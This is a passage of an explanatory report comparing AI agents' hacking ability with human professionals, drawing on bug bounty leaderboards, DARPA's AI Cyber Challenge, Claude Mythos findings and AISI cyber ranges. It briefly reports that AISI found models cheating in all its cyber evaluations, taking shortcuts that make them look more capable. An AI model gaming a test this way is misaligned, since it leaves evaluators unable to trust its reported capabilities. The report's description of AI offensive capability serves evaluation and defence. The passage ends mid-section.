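The short engagement could have favoured either side. Most penetration tests last one to two weeks, which would give people time to follow up on early findings. In some hacking contests, agents started quickly and then fell behind, but ARTEMIS was still finding flaws near the end of its ten hours, when nearly all the professionals had stopped.

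The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious activity that they would normally have blocked. An agent that probes several machines at once may be easier to detect than a careful person, so real defences might have hindered ARTEMIS more than the professionals.

The researchers also designed ARTEMIS and the scoring system. In an appendix, they describe studying Participant 2's session and then designing a second version of the scaffold. They don't say clearly whether this was one of the two versions in the contest. If it was, ARTEMIS had some help from one of its human competitors.

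### Tests with newer models

All of these agents ran on models from 2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models against professionals on a live network. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) presented a paper with the same title at ICLR, a machine learning conference, but it reports the original contest with the same scores.

Newer agents appear to be considerably better. Lovelace and colleagues' newer agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, solved all three of their public practice targets, including two that the older agent never finished. But they changed the scaffold as well as the model, and no professionals took part. A writer for Infosecurity Magazine (*The Beginning of the End of Human Penetration Testing*) tried many AI tools alongside human testers and found the tools much faster, with "identical or better accuracy", though this was one person's experience rather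 than a controlled comparison.

*AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports less encouraging findings from a review of 111 studies from 2025 and 2026. Agents manage the separate stages of an attack but often lose track of passwords and routes from one stage to the next. They also still take plausible output as proof that an action worked, as ARTEMIS did at the login page. In one benchmark, complete attacks succeeded 31% of the time. Incalmo, which found nothing at Stanford, reached its targets in 37 of 40 laboratory environments.

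## Finding unknown vulnerabilities in real software

In the university penetration test, ten professionals searched the same network as the agents, so the researchers could compare what each side found and missed. That is rarely possible when an AI looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, because nobody knows in advance which flaws exist, and usually no group of people searches the same code under the same conditions. This leaves two rougher human baselines. One is the record of people who earn money by finding flaws in the same market. The other is the set of flaws that human reviewers and older tools missed.

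### First place on HackerOne

HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes, in which organizations invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems and usually pay for valid reports. In June 2025, XBOW, an AI system from a start-up of the same name, took first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. It was the first AI product from any company to do so, according to The Star's *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot* (2025). By August it had also topped the global leaderboards. *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) presents this as proof that AI can match human security research, though Waisman is XBOW's head of security.

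HackerOne's leaderboard ranks hunters by reputation, which depends on how many flaws they have reported and how important each one is, so it rewards volume as well as skill. HackerOne also scores the impact of flaws from 1 to 50. XBOW's score was about 17, which reflects mostly low- and medium-severity flaws, according to CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* If reputation were the sum of the impact scores, a person with 20 reports averaging 40 would have 800 points, while a system with 200 reports averaging 17 would have 3,400.

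XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* lists the outcomes of nearly all of its roughly 1,060 reports:

| Outcome | Reports | Share of reports with a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 15% |
| Accepted but not yet resolved | 303 | 34% |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 | 23% |
| Informative only | 209 | 24% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 4% |
| New or awaiting a decision | 158 | – |

About 49% of the reports with a decision were both new and accepted. A duplicate usually describes a real flaw that someone else reported first, and counting duplicates as valid raises the share to 72%. XBOW also claims that the programmes confirmed every submission as a real security issue, which does not fit these counts. XBOW says many of the "informative" reports described types of flaw that a programme's rules excluded, so more than 72% may have been technically correct.

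Before HackerOne's client companies saw XBOW's reports, automated validators tested each finding and then XBOW's security staff reviewed it, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. People also helped work out which systems each programme allowed XBOW to examine. The leaderboard therefore compared individual hunters with a funded company, its staff and its software, which is why HackerOne later ranked companies and individuals separately. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that the system cost more to run than it earned in bounties.

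A year later, another AI security company, Tenzai, came first on HackerOne's reputation leaderboard for the third quarter of 2026, according to SBS's *중 개방형 AI모델 쓴 보안업체, 해커 경쟁서 1위*. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* describes this as a three-month hacking contest and reports that Tenzai won it with models from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Tenzai said that it had used Z.ai's GLM 5.2.

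Tenzai's win is good evidence that a company can reach the top without the restricted American models. It is weaker evidence of skill, because a rank does not show how many reports were valid, how severe the flaws were or how much the company's staff contributed. The leaderboards also reset every quarter (FireCompass, 2026), so they favour whoever searches most intensively that quarter. FireCompass, which sells security testing, says its own agent reached third place on a US leaderboard for companies, using a computing budget of about $5,000 a month.

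### What bug hunters still do better

HackerOne's managers think people are better than AI tools at finding flaws in how a business works. Its co-founder Michiel Prins said in 2025 that tools like XBOW excelled in volume but not yet in business impact. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), chief executive Kara Sprague made a similar argument. Her examples include a refund process that customers can abuse and an approval step they can bypass. These flaws can exist even when the code works as written, so the hunter has to understand what the business intended.

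HackerOne has a commercial interest in this view, because it sells access to human researchers. Sprague's supporting figures are also ambiguous. HackerOne's payouts to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, but many of those researchers use AI. In HackerOne's survey, 85% said they were building their AI skills.

There is also a technical reason to expect the division she describes. Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that AI tools do best on flaws that a program can easily confirm. A system can try many approaches to such a flaw and keep the one that works, but no simple automatic test can show that a refund policy has a loophole.

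By 2026, it was hard to find a purely human baseline among top competitors. At Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest to break into current products, every team used language models for some part of its work, according to Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). One exception was a live bounty event for the sportswear company Puma, where the winners used no automation, according to YesWeHack's *Rickrolling the World Cup, unleashing AI across Google*. YesWeHack sells access to human hunters, so it has a commercial interest in this claim.

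### A contest with a known number of flaws

Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, was an early example outside the bounty market. In 2024, it found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, and the developers fixed it before it appeared in an official release. The flaw was recent, so human reviewers had not had years to find it.

Unlike most searches of real software, the AI Cyber Challenge had a known number of flaws to find. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, explains that teams built systems to find and repair flaws in real C and Java projects without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organizers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. The systems found 54 of them and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

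That is 77% of the planted flaws, but DARPA announced 86%. The difference comes from the denominator. *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, from ARPA-H, a health research agency involved in the contest, counts 63 challenges in the final, and 54 is 86% of 63. The announcement also says that teams patched 68% of the identified flaws, but that is 43 out of 63. Dividing 43 by the 54 identified flaws gives 80%.

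The 77% is the combined result of all the teams, and each system alone may have found far fewer flaws. No human team searched the same code, so it is unknown whether experts would have found more than 54. No system found the other 16 planted flaws. In ordinary software, misses like these go unnoticed because nobody knows the flaws are there.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted, six in C projects and 12 in Java projects. The maintainers of one C project found and fixed one of these flaws in parallel.

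DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per successful task. A task could be proof of a flaw, a patch or an assessment of someone else's report, and several teams could succeed at the same one. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws they found, although the money also paid for patches. That figure excludes the two years of work building the systems.

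### Flaws that had stood for decades

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and open-source developers access so that they could fix their software first. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

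Carlini and colleagues' best-known example was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It let an attacker crash a machine over the network. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. It could make FFmpeg write to memory it should not access, but the researchers thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack and did not rate it critical.

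The search was largely automatic. Anthropic's software ran many copies of the model, each on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. Most of the flaws described in detail involve unsafe use of memory, which standard tools can confirm reliably, so the system could pick out its successes from many attempts. Human contractors checked the most serious findings before Anthropic reported them.

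Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, disputes the widespread belief that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models, and criticizes Anthropic for releasing too little detail. Anthropic has one comparison that holds effort roughly constant, in which it ran Mythos and two earlier Claude models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects. The earlier models each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two least serious categories, and Mythos produced 595. This supports a real improvement over Anthropic's earlier models, but the comparison did not include other companies' models.

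### How many of the findings were real

By May 2026, Mythos had produced 23,019 possible findings in more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to Anthropic figures that Fluid Attacks repeats. Security firms or Anthropic staff had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical in severity. They judged 90.6% valid and 62.4% as serious as claimed. Anthropic says its partners found more than 10,000 further high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software within a month.

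Few of the open-source findings had led to a fix. Anthropic's dashboard showed that by 22 May it had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 patches (Openwall, 2026). Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. The ledger listed 2,736 of the 26,153 findings. Maintainers had fixed 202 of those listed, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. A separate Anthropic dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two counts. He works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities.

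Garrity sees the withdrawals as a reason to doubt that more than 90% of the findings are valid. Of the findings the ledger lists as fixed, withdrawn or duplicate, only 45% are fixed. But maintainers still had more than 2,000 reports to deal with, and rejecting a mistaken report may take an afternoon while a fix can take months. The early outcomes could include a disproportionate share of rejections, so 45% is not a good estimate of the final share that will be fixed.

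The gap in severity ratings is harder to dismiss. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In April, contractors working for Anthropic had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. Anthropic says it sends the findings it rates most severe to human reviewers first, which would tend to select flaws the model had overrated. Even so, the claim of "thousands of critical flaws" is much less certain when it rests on the model's own ratings.

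### What the maintainers found

Firefox's developers provided the strongest independent support. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos had found. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22. Mozilla considers Mythos as capable as the world's best security researchers and had found no category or complexity of flaw that people could find and the model could not. Mozilla also thought an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen so far.

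Mozilla is not an independent judge, because it worked with Anthropic on the search. But it had to examine and fix the flaws in its own product, so its count is better evidence than a count of unreviewed reports. Its judgement about elite researchers is less certain, because it is based on years of experience with their work rather than a test in which they searched the same code.

However, someone ran Mythos on 178,000 lines of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, and sent a report to its founder, Daniel Stenberg. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but his team accepted only one, of low severity. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, concludes that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing.

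The two results are compatible. Firefox is much larger than curl, and several other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg acknowledges that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find. He doubts that Mythos is much better than those tools, but he considers AI tools in general significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyser.

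The broader pattern of reports to curl supports him. By May 2026, the project was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and the reports were better than ever. Researchers were using AI extensively, and the team had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for a single release. But none of the vulnerabilities found in recent years was severe. In later AI scanning, 41 of 45 findings were real problems, but Stenberg describes them as trivial and says AI tends to find problems that no user has ever run into.

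Other developers soon reported finding very old flaws too. In August 2026, Z.ai said that its GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities, some about 40 years old, in 269 projects (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). Fewer than half were of medium or high severity. Z.ai also claimed that GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, on a test of finding known flaws, but much lower on turning flaws into working attacks. Nobody had independently verified these scores (CNA, *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*).

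### Does "missed for years" mean "better than people"?

It is tempting to infer that a model is better than every expert who had the chance to find a 27-year-old flaw and did not. But the age of a flaw measures how long it was there, not how many experts looked for it. If each careful review has a probability *h* of finding a flaw, and *n* people review the code independently, then

$$P(\text{flaw survives})=(1-h)^n$$

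If each review has a 20% chance (*h*) of finding a flaw, the flaw has a 51% chance of surviving three reviews and about a 0.1% chance of surviving 30. Developers have little reason to reread old code that works, so even a famous project may contain files that few experts have studied closely. Heavy automated testing can also miss flaws. FFmpeg's developers and outside researchers had long fuzzed the program, feeding it huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. But the old flaw appeared only with a video unlike any in normal use, which random inputs could easily fail to produce.

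A reviewer can also find flaws that others missed without being better than they are. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws and two equally good reviewers each find half of them, independently. The second will find about 25 that the first missed, and the first will have found about 25 that the second missed. Listing only the flaws that the second reviewer added would make that reviewer look better. Models have almost always been the second reviewer, because people searched the code first.

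A fair comparison would therefore also count the flaws that people find and models miss, but developers rarely publish failed searches. PentesterLab (2026) describes one failed search, in which an autonomous agent spent almost 12 hours on a web application and missed a flaw that had not yet been published. In the university penetration test, eight of ten professionals found a critical flaw that the best agent missed. Neither case involved Mythos, and newer models may miss fewer flaws.

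The scale of the search also matters. Anthropic ran its system about 1,000 times on OpenBSD. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If each run had a 0.3% chance of finding a particular flaw, 1,000 independent runs would find it about 95% of the time. A system can therefore look impressive over 1,000 runs even if a human expert with the same chance of success per attempt would look hopeless.

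But all 1,000 runs together cost under $20,000 and also found several dozen other flaws. Clients typically pay a penetration tester $2,000 to $2,500 a day, so the same money would buy eight to ten days of one person's work. One expert probably could not examine an operating system as thoroughly in that time. The cost of the search therefore weakens claims about the model's skill in a single attempt, but does little to weaken claims about what it can find on a fixed budget.

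It is much harder for sceptics to argue that nobody had looked for flaws in Firefox than in OpenBSD or FFmpeg. Mozilla has its own red team, uses fuzzing and has years of experience with reports from leading researchers. It says even one flaw of this kind in such a well-defended product would have caused alarm in 2025, and Mythos found 271. According to Mozilla, experts find flaws that fuzzing misses because they can reason through the code, but there are too few experts to examine all of it. On this account, the model reasoned as well as the experts and exceeded them mainly in how much code it could examine.

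The best evidence that Mythos has skill beyond searching widely comes from the exploits it built, which are working methods of using a flaw. Building one often requires a long chain of correct steps. Anthropic had its models try to exploit flaws in an earlier version of Firefox that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 built working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos built 181. Carlini and colleagues say that only experts could previously have done some of this work, but the test had no human participants. They describe the techniques Mythos used as well understood, though the flaws and the ways it combined them were new, and note that most human experts also reuse known techniques.

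## Simulated company networks and tasks timed by human experts

Anthropic's test of Firefox exploits had no human participants, and paying experts to attempt the same work would have been expensive. A cheaper baseline is the time an expert needs for each task, which is measured once or estimated. Researchers find the longest tasks that a model can complete, and they can compare every later model with the same human times without hiring the experts again.

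Researchers call this measure a time horizon. In the Cyber Apocalypse contest, for example, agents had a 50% time horizon of about one hour, meaning they solved about half of the puzzles that took people an hour. The horizon is based on how long people take, and the model may need only a few minutes.

### How to calculate a time horizon

Petrov and Volkov took the measure from METR, an organization that tests AI models, which had found a horizon of about an hour in software engineering. The calculation fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

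$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half for any *b*.

Suppose a model completes eight of ten tasks that take people 15 minutes, and two of ten that take people four hours. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. From 15 minutes to four hours, the human time doubles four times and the odds halve four times, so *b* is 1 and each doubling of the human time halves the odds. The odds are therefore 2 to 1 at half an hour and even at one hour. The model's horizon is one hour, although none of the tasks took people exactly that long.

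With tasks of many lengths, no curve fits every result exactly, so a computer finds the values of *h* and *b* that make the observed results most likely. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. This model's 80% horizon is only 15 minutes, which is a better guide for someone who needs the model to succeed most of the time.

The method needs some failures as well as successes. If a model completes every task, its horizon could be anywhere above the longest one.

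### Measured and estimated human times

A horizon is only as accurate as the human times used to calculate it. If the tasks listed at four hours in the example actually take people two hours, the model's horizon falls from 60 minutes to 42, even though its results have not changed.

The human times that Petrov and Volkov measured include breaks and leave out the teams that never found the flag. Hiring professionals and timing them at work would exclude the breaks, but it wouldn't account for people who fail. Suppose ten professionals have eight hours each for a task. Four finish, in five hours on average, and six run out of time. Recording this as a five-hour task would count only the fastest people and understate the time a typical member of the group needs, which is more than eight hours.

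Estimates cost much less than timed trials and may be the only practical choice for work that would take an expert days. But a task's designer already knows the solution and can easily underestimate how long others would spend on dead ends. Estimates also leave out the possibility that an expert would fail, which a timed trial could reveal.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses a coarser baseline, sorting its capture-the-flag tasks by the skill they require, from technical non-expert through apprentice and practitioner to expert. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The labels describe who the tasks are meant for, not how well people scored on them, so this result does not mean that Mythos is better than 73% of experts or that a typical expert would solve fewer tasks.

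OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished one reverse-engineering task in AISI's test in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while a human expert could spend about 12 hours on it, according to Digital Today. That would make the model about 70 times as fast, but the ratio is for a single task, and it is unclear whether AISI timed an expert or estimated the 12 hours. If the figure is an estimate, readers could easily mistake it for a measurement. A time horizon does not use the model's speed, so the success would count the same if GPT-5.5 had taken a day.

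### How fast the horizons are growing

In May 2026, AISI reported that the length of tasks leading models could complete alone in its "narrow cyber suite" was doubling every few months. The doubling time had shortened, and the latest models had exceeded the institute's earlier trends. According to Tech Jack Solutions, AISI had previously estimated the doubling time at about 4.7 months. At that rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year.

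If a horizon rises from *H*₁ to *H*₂ over *m* months, the doubling time is

$$d=\frac{m}{\log_2(H_2/H_1)}$$

A rise from one hour to eight hours in a year is three doublings, so *d* is four months. If the researchers had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, the true rise would be from half an hour to four hours, and *d* would be the same. But errors that grow with the length of the task do change *d*. If the researchers had overestimated only the long tasks, and the true rise was from one hour to four, *d* would be six months. Researchers are more likely to rely on estimates for long tasks, because these are the most expensive to time.

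Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens an agent can use, and AISI found that raising the cap changes how difficult a task agents can solve and how fast the leading models seem to improve. If newer models can use more tokens productively and older ones get stuck early, a low cap will understate the progress between them.

Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Unless someone checks how a model reached the answer, a shortcut may count as a successful attack and lengthen the model's measured horizon.

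According to AISI, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, the open-weight models' horizons would be about a third to a half as long as those of the current leading closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

### The Last Ones

AISI builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, in which each step depends on earlier ones. Separate tasks do not test this. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network and takes 32 steps to complete. The human baseline of 20 hours is AISI's estimate, not a recorded time.

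Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version finished in six of ten attempts in May, and GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten. The newer Mythos also completed Cooling Tower, a range with an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed Cooling Tower before, and GPT-5.5 did not complete it.

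With only ten attempts each, the 95% intervals run from 11% to 60% for the April version of Mythos and from 31% to 83% for the May version, so the doubling could be due to chance. If success falls with task length as it did in the earlier example, the April version's 30% success rate on a 20-hour task implies a horizon of about nine hours, and the May version's 60% implies 30 hours. Applying the same calculation to the ends of the intervals gives 2 to 30 hours for the April version and 9 to 99 hours for the May version. These ranges hold only if the 20-hour estimate is correct and this one network is representative of others.

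A long chain of steps also magnifies small differences in skill. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, and a single failure ended the attempt, a model that got each step right 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its attempts. Raising that figure to 98.4% would raise the completion rate to 60%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they show why a model's completion rate on a range can double without the model becoming twice as good at hacking.

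Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and the models were still making progress when they reached it, so a larger budget would probably have raised their success rates. The 20 hours are an estimate of how long people would need to finish, not a limit on their attempts, and nobody knows how many would give up or fail.

### Zero Energy

By December 2026, two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes the range as having stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack route.

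AISI spent five months on the range, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, helped review its security architecture. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* gives details from the institute's technical report. The network manages the accounts of its corporate, management and research divisions in separate systems. It encrypts or digitally signs its internal traffic, reserves one workstation for administrators, and runs software that looks for attacks on individual machines.

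The models started on a machine connected to the network, but they had no login details. They had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows computers and prove it by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password. AISI gave them no guidance beyond this goal.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
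| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, less than the limit for a single attempt at The Last Ones. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, which some headlines gave as "five hours", and cost about $50. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* also reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

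GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 75%. Even that would be far more reliable than the first results on The Last Ones. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so they are good evidence that the model can break into this network repeatedly, and much weaker evidence about how many other networks it could break into.

### What made Zero Energy easier than a real network

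AISI turned off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, so the results describe what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. Software on individual machines could respond automatically, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for an intruder during the many hours a typical run took. Like the test on Stanford's network, this one therefore cannot show whether an agent could get past people trying to stop it.

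The researchers also had to disable a group of Windows protections that did not work well on a simulated machine running inside another. One of these was Credential Guard, which helps protect stored login details. The network's software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

A misconfigured router also helped the models by letting them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside. In effect, they began as an attacker who had already got past the outer defences but had no login details. AISI plans to correct the fault and test models from both outside and inside the network.

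The range may have been harder to attack than a real network in some ways, because it was small, had no real users to make mistakes, and had none of the neglected old systems that companies accumulate. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The range also had no cloud services, which most organizations now use and which could make a real network easier or harder to attack.

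Haigh warns that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or avoid a capable security team. But he thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies without human help. This is a reasonable reading, since an attacker who can try many companies does not need to succeed against the best-defended ones.

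The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person guiding the agent could improve them. That argument concerns how much skill the researchers drew out of the models. It does not establish a floor for the range AISI meant to build, because the models might have succeeded less often without the router fault and with every protection switched on.

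### No human result on Zero Energy

It is unclear whether any person has tried to break into Zero Energy. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists three models and no human participants.

The design review is the closest thing to a human result. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on another site's summary, the NCSC's reviewers found no complete route to the goal. This doesn't show that the models found something government experts had missed, because the reviewers were checking a design, not spending 15 hours attacking a working network. The router fault was also a mistake in the setup, so it may have opened routes that the design did not contain.

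Results on Zero Energy therefore show what a model can do, but not how it compares with humans. A team of professional penetration testers might solve the range every time or never. Without a human completion time, the range also can't be used to estimate a time horizon, however many times a model completes it.

The cost is easier to compare. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 would buy 30 to 40 minutes of a penetration tester's time at the usual daily rate, assuming an eight-hour day. No professional could plausibly attack a hardened network from start to finish in that time. The model would therefore probably cost less than any professional who could solve the range, though the $168 excludes the cost of developing the model and preparing the test.

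How the models worked is more relevant to the imitation ceiling than their speed or cost. AISI observed them forming hypotheses about the protected services, designing experiments to test those hypotheses, and building or repairing their own tools. The institute had not seen this on its earlier ranges and describes some of the work as original research. This suggests that the models did more than repeat a known attack from start to finish, though each technique may still have combined ideas that people had already published. It is not evidence of superhuman skill, because human experts also work this way.

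The apparent leap over GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, may be partly due to scoring only complete attacks, since a modest improvement on each step can turn constant failure into regular success. The new way of working suggests that something else changed too, but the results do not show whether reinforcement learning was responsible.

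## Whether reinforcement learning takes hacking past the human level

The OpenAI models that broke into Zero Energy worked in ways AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Reinforcement learning (RL) is an obvious possible cause, because it can reward an attack that nobody has described. But researchers cannot separate RL's effect from everything else that changed by comparing finished models. The best evidence comes from much smaller open models, which researchers can test before and after each stage of training.

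### Why hacking suits reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and training can take tens of thousands of attempts. Reliably scoring a persuasion attempt requires a conversation with a person, but a program can often score a hacking attempt in seconds by checking whether the model has submitted the right flag or read a file that only an administrator can open.

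Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, describes this kind of training in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Its model is given a real software project and a description of a known bug, and must produce an input that triggers the bug. The input does not have to resemble one that a person has found.

The check has to be accurate, because a program can crash for many reasons. One common method accepts an input if it crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. This gives wrong answers if the repair was incomplete, or if the developers changed something else at the same time. A language model did not work as the judge either, because it gave different verdicts on the same input. Xiaomi instead requires the type of crash and its location to match the original bug report.

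A test that accepts a few wrong answers slightly overstates a model's score, but it does more damage in training, where it teaches the model to produce more of those answers. *ExploitBench* (2026) similarly warns that a model given hints during training may learn to depend on them instead of learning to carry out the attack.

RL is less useful where success can't be checked automatically, as with finding ways that customers could abuse a refund policy. Researchers were also slow to apply it to hacking. In February 2026, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* still called training agents in cybersecurity environments "underexplored", though it predicted this would change because success there is so easy to verify.

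### What the rise in hacking scores can show

The first piece of evidence for RL's role is timing. In late 2024, developers began releasing reasoning models, which they train with RL to work through a problem before answering. Over the next year and a half, models went from solving none of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks to solving most of them.

In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) gave several models eight attempts at each of 50 code-breaking puzzles. When the models could run their own programs, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 92% of the puzzles at least once, and GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model OpenAI released the same month, solved 34%. Without that ability, they solved 32% and 26%. Most of o3's advantage therefore came from using a tool over several steps, which is the sort of behaviour that RL can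 reward.

The newest models have also done things earlier models did not. According to Help Net Security, the two Astra models devised new techniques when they got stuck on Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, some in widely used software, that GPT-5.6 Sol had not found.

It is hard to attribute the gains to reinforcement learning because nearly everything else improved over the same period. Developers built larger models and better scaffolds, and testers allowed much bigger computing budgets. The scaffold alone almost tripled GPT-5's score on Stanford's network. *ExploitBench* provides some evidence that bigger budgets don't fully explain the gains, since most agents that failed at the hardest stages had not run out of budget. That still leaves model size, training data and the type of training as possible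 explanations.

Developers could settle much of this, but they publish few details. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced significant advances in agentic coding and cybersecurity in the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The two advances may have a common cause, such as RL on programming tasks, but the announcement is equally consistent with separate training for hacking. Xiaomi is unusually open about the hacking tasks it used.

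Skill at programming does not always carry over to hacking. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned to repair software. It solved 12.7% of a set of hacking puzzles, while a general-purpose model of the same size from the same family solved 23.2%. A 7-billion-parameter version solved none, mainly because it no longer followed instructions properly. These were small models trained by imitation, so the broader reinforcement learning used to train a leading model might transfer better.

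### The experiment that would separate the causes

A proper test would compare three versions of one base model: one with no further training, one trained to copy successful attacks, and one trained with RL. All three would attempt new tasks with the same scaffold and budget, and human experts would attempt those tasks under the same time limit. If only the RL version beat the experts, RL would be the best explanation.

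Four experiments with open models come close to parts of this design. Two, both by Zhuo and colleagues, used imitation alone. *Cyber-Zero* built its examples from people's written solutions to old puzzles. Its successor, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), recorded models solving puzzles in working environments. Muzsai and colleagues used RL alone on their code-breaking puzzles. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) used imitation followed by RL and is the only one of the four with a human result.

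| Experiment | Model | Before training | After imitation | After RL | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-Zero | Qwen3 32B | 22.0% | 33.4% | – | – |
| CTF-Dojo | Qwen3 32B | 22.0% | 31.9% | – | – |
| Muzsai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 10% or 35% | – | 88% | – |
| Normann and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 40.8% | 79.2% | 93.3% | About 75% |

The rows use different tasks, and Muzsai and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

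### What imitation achieved

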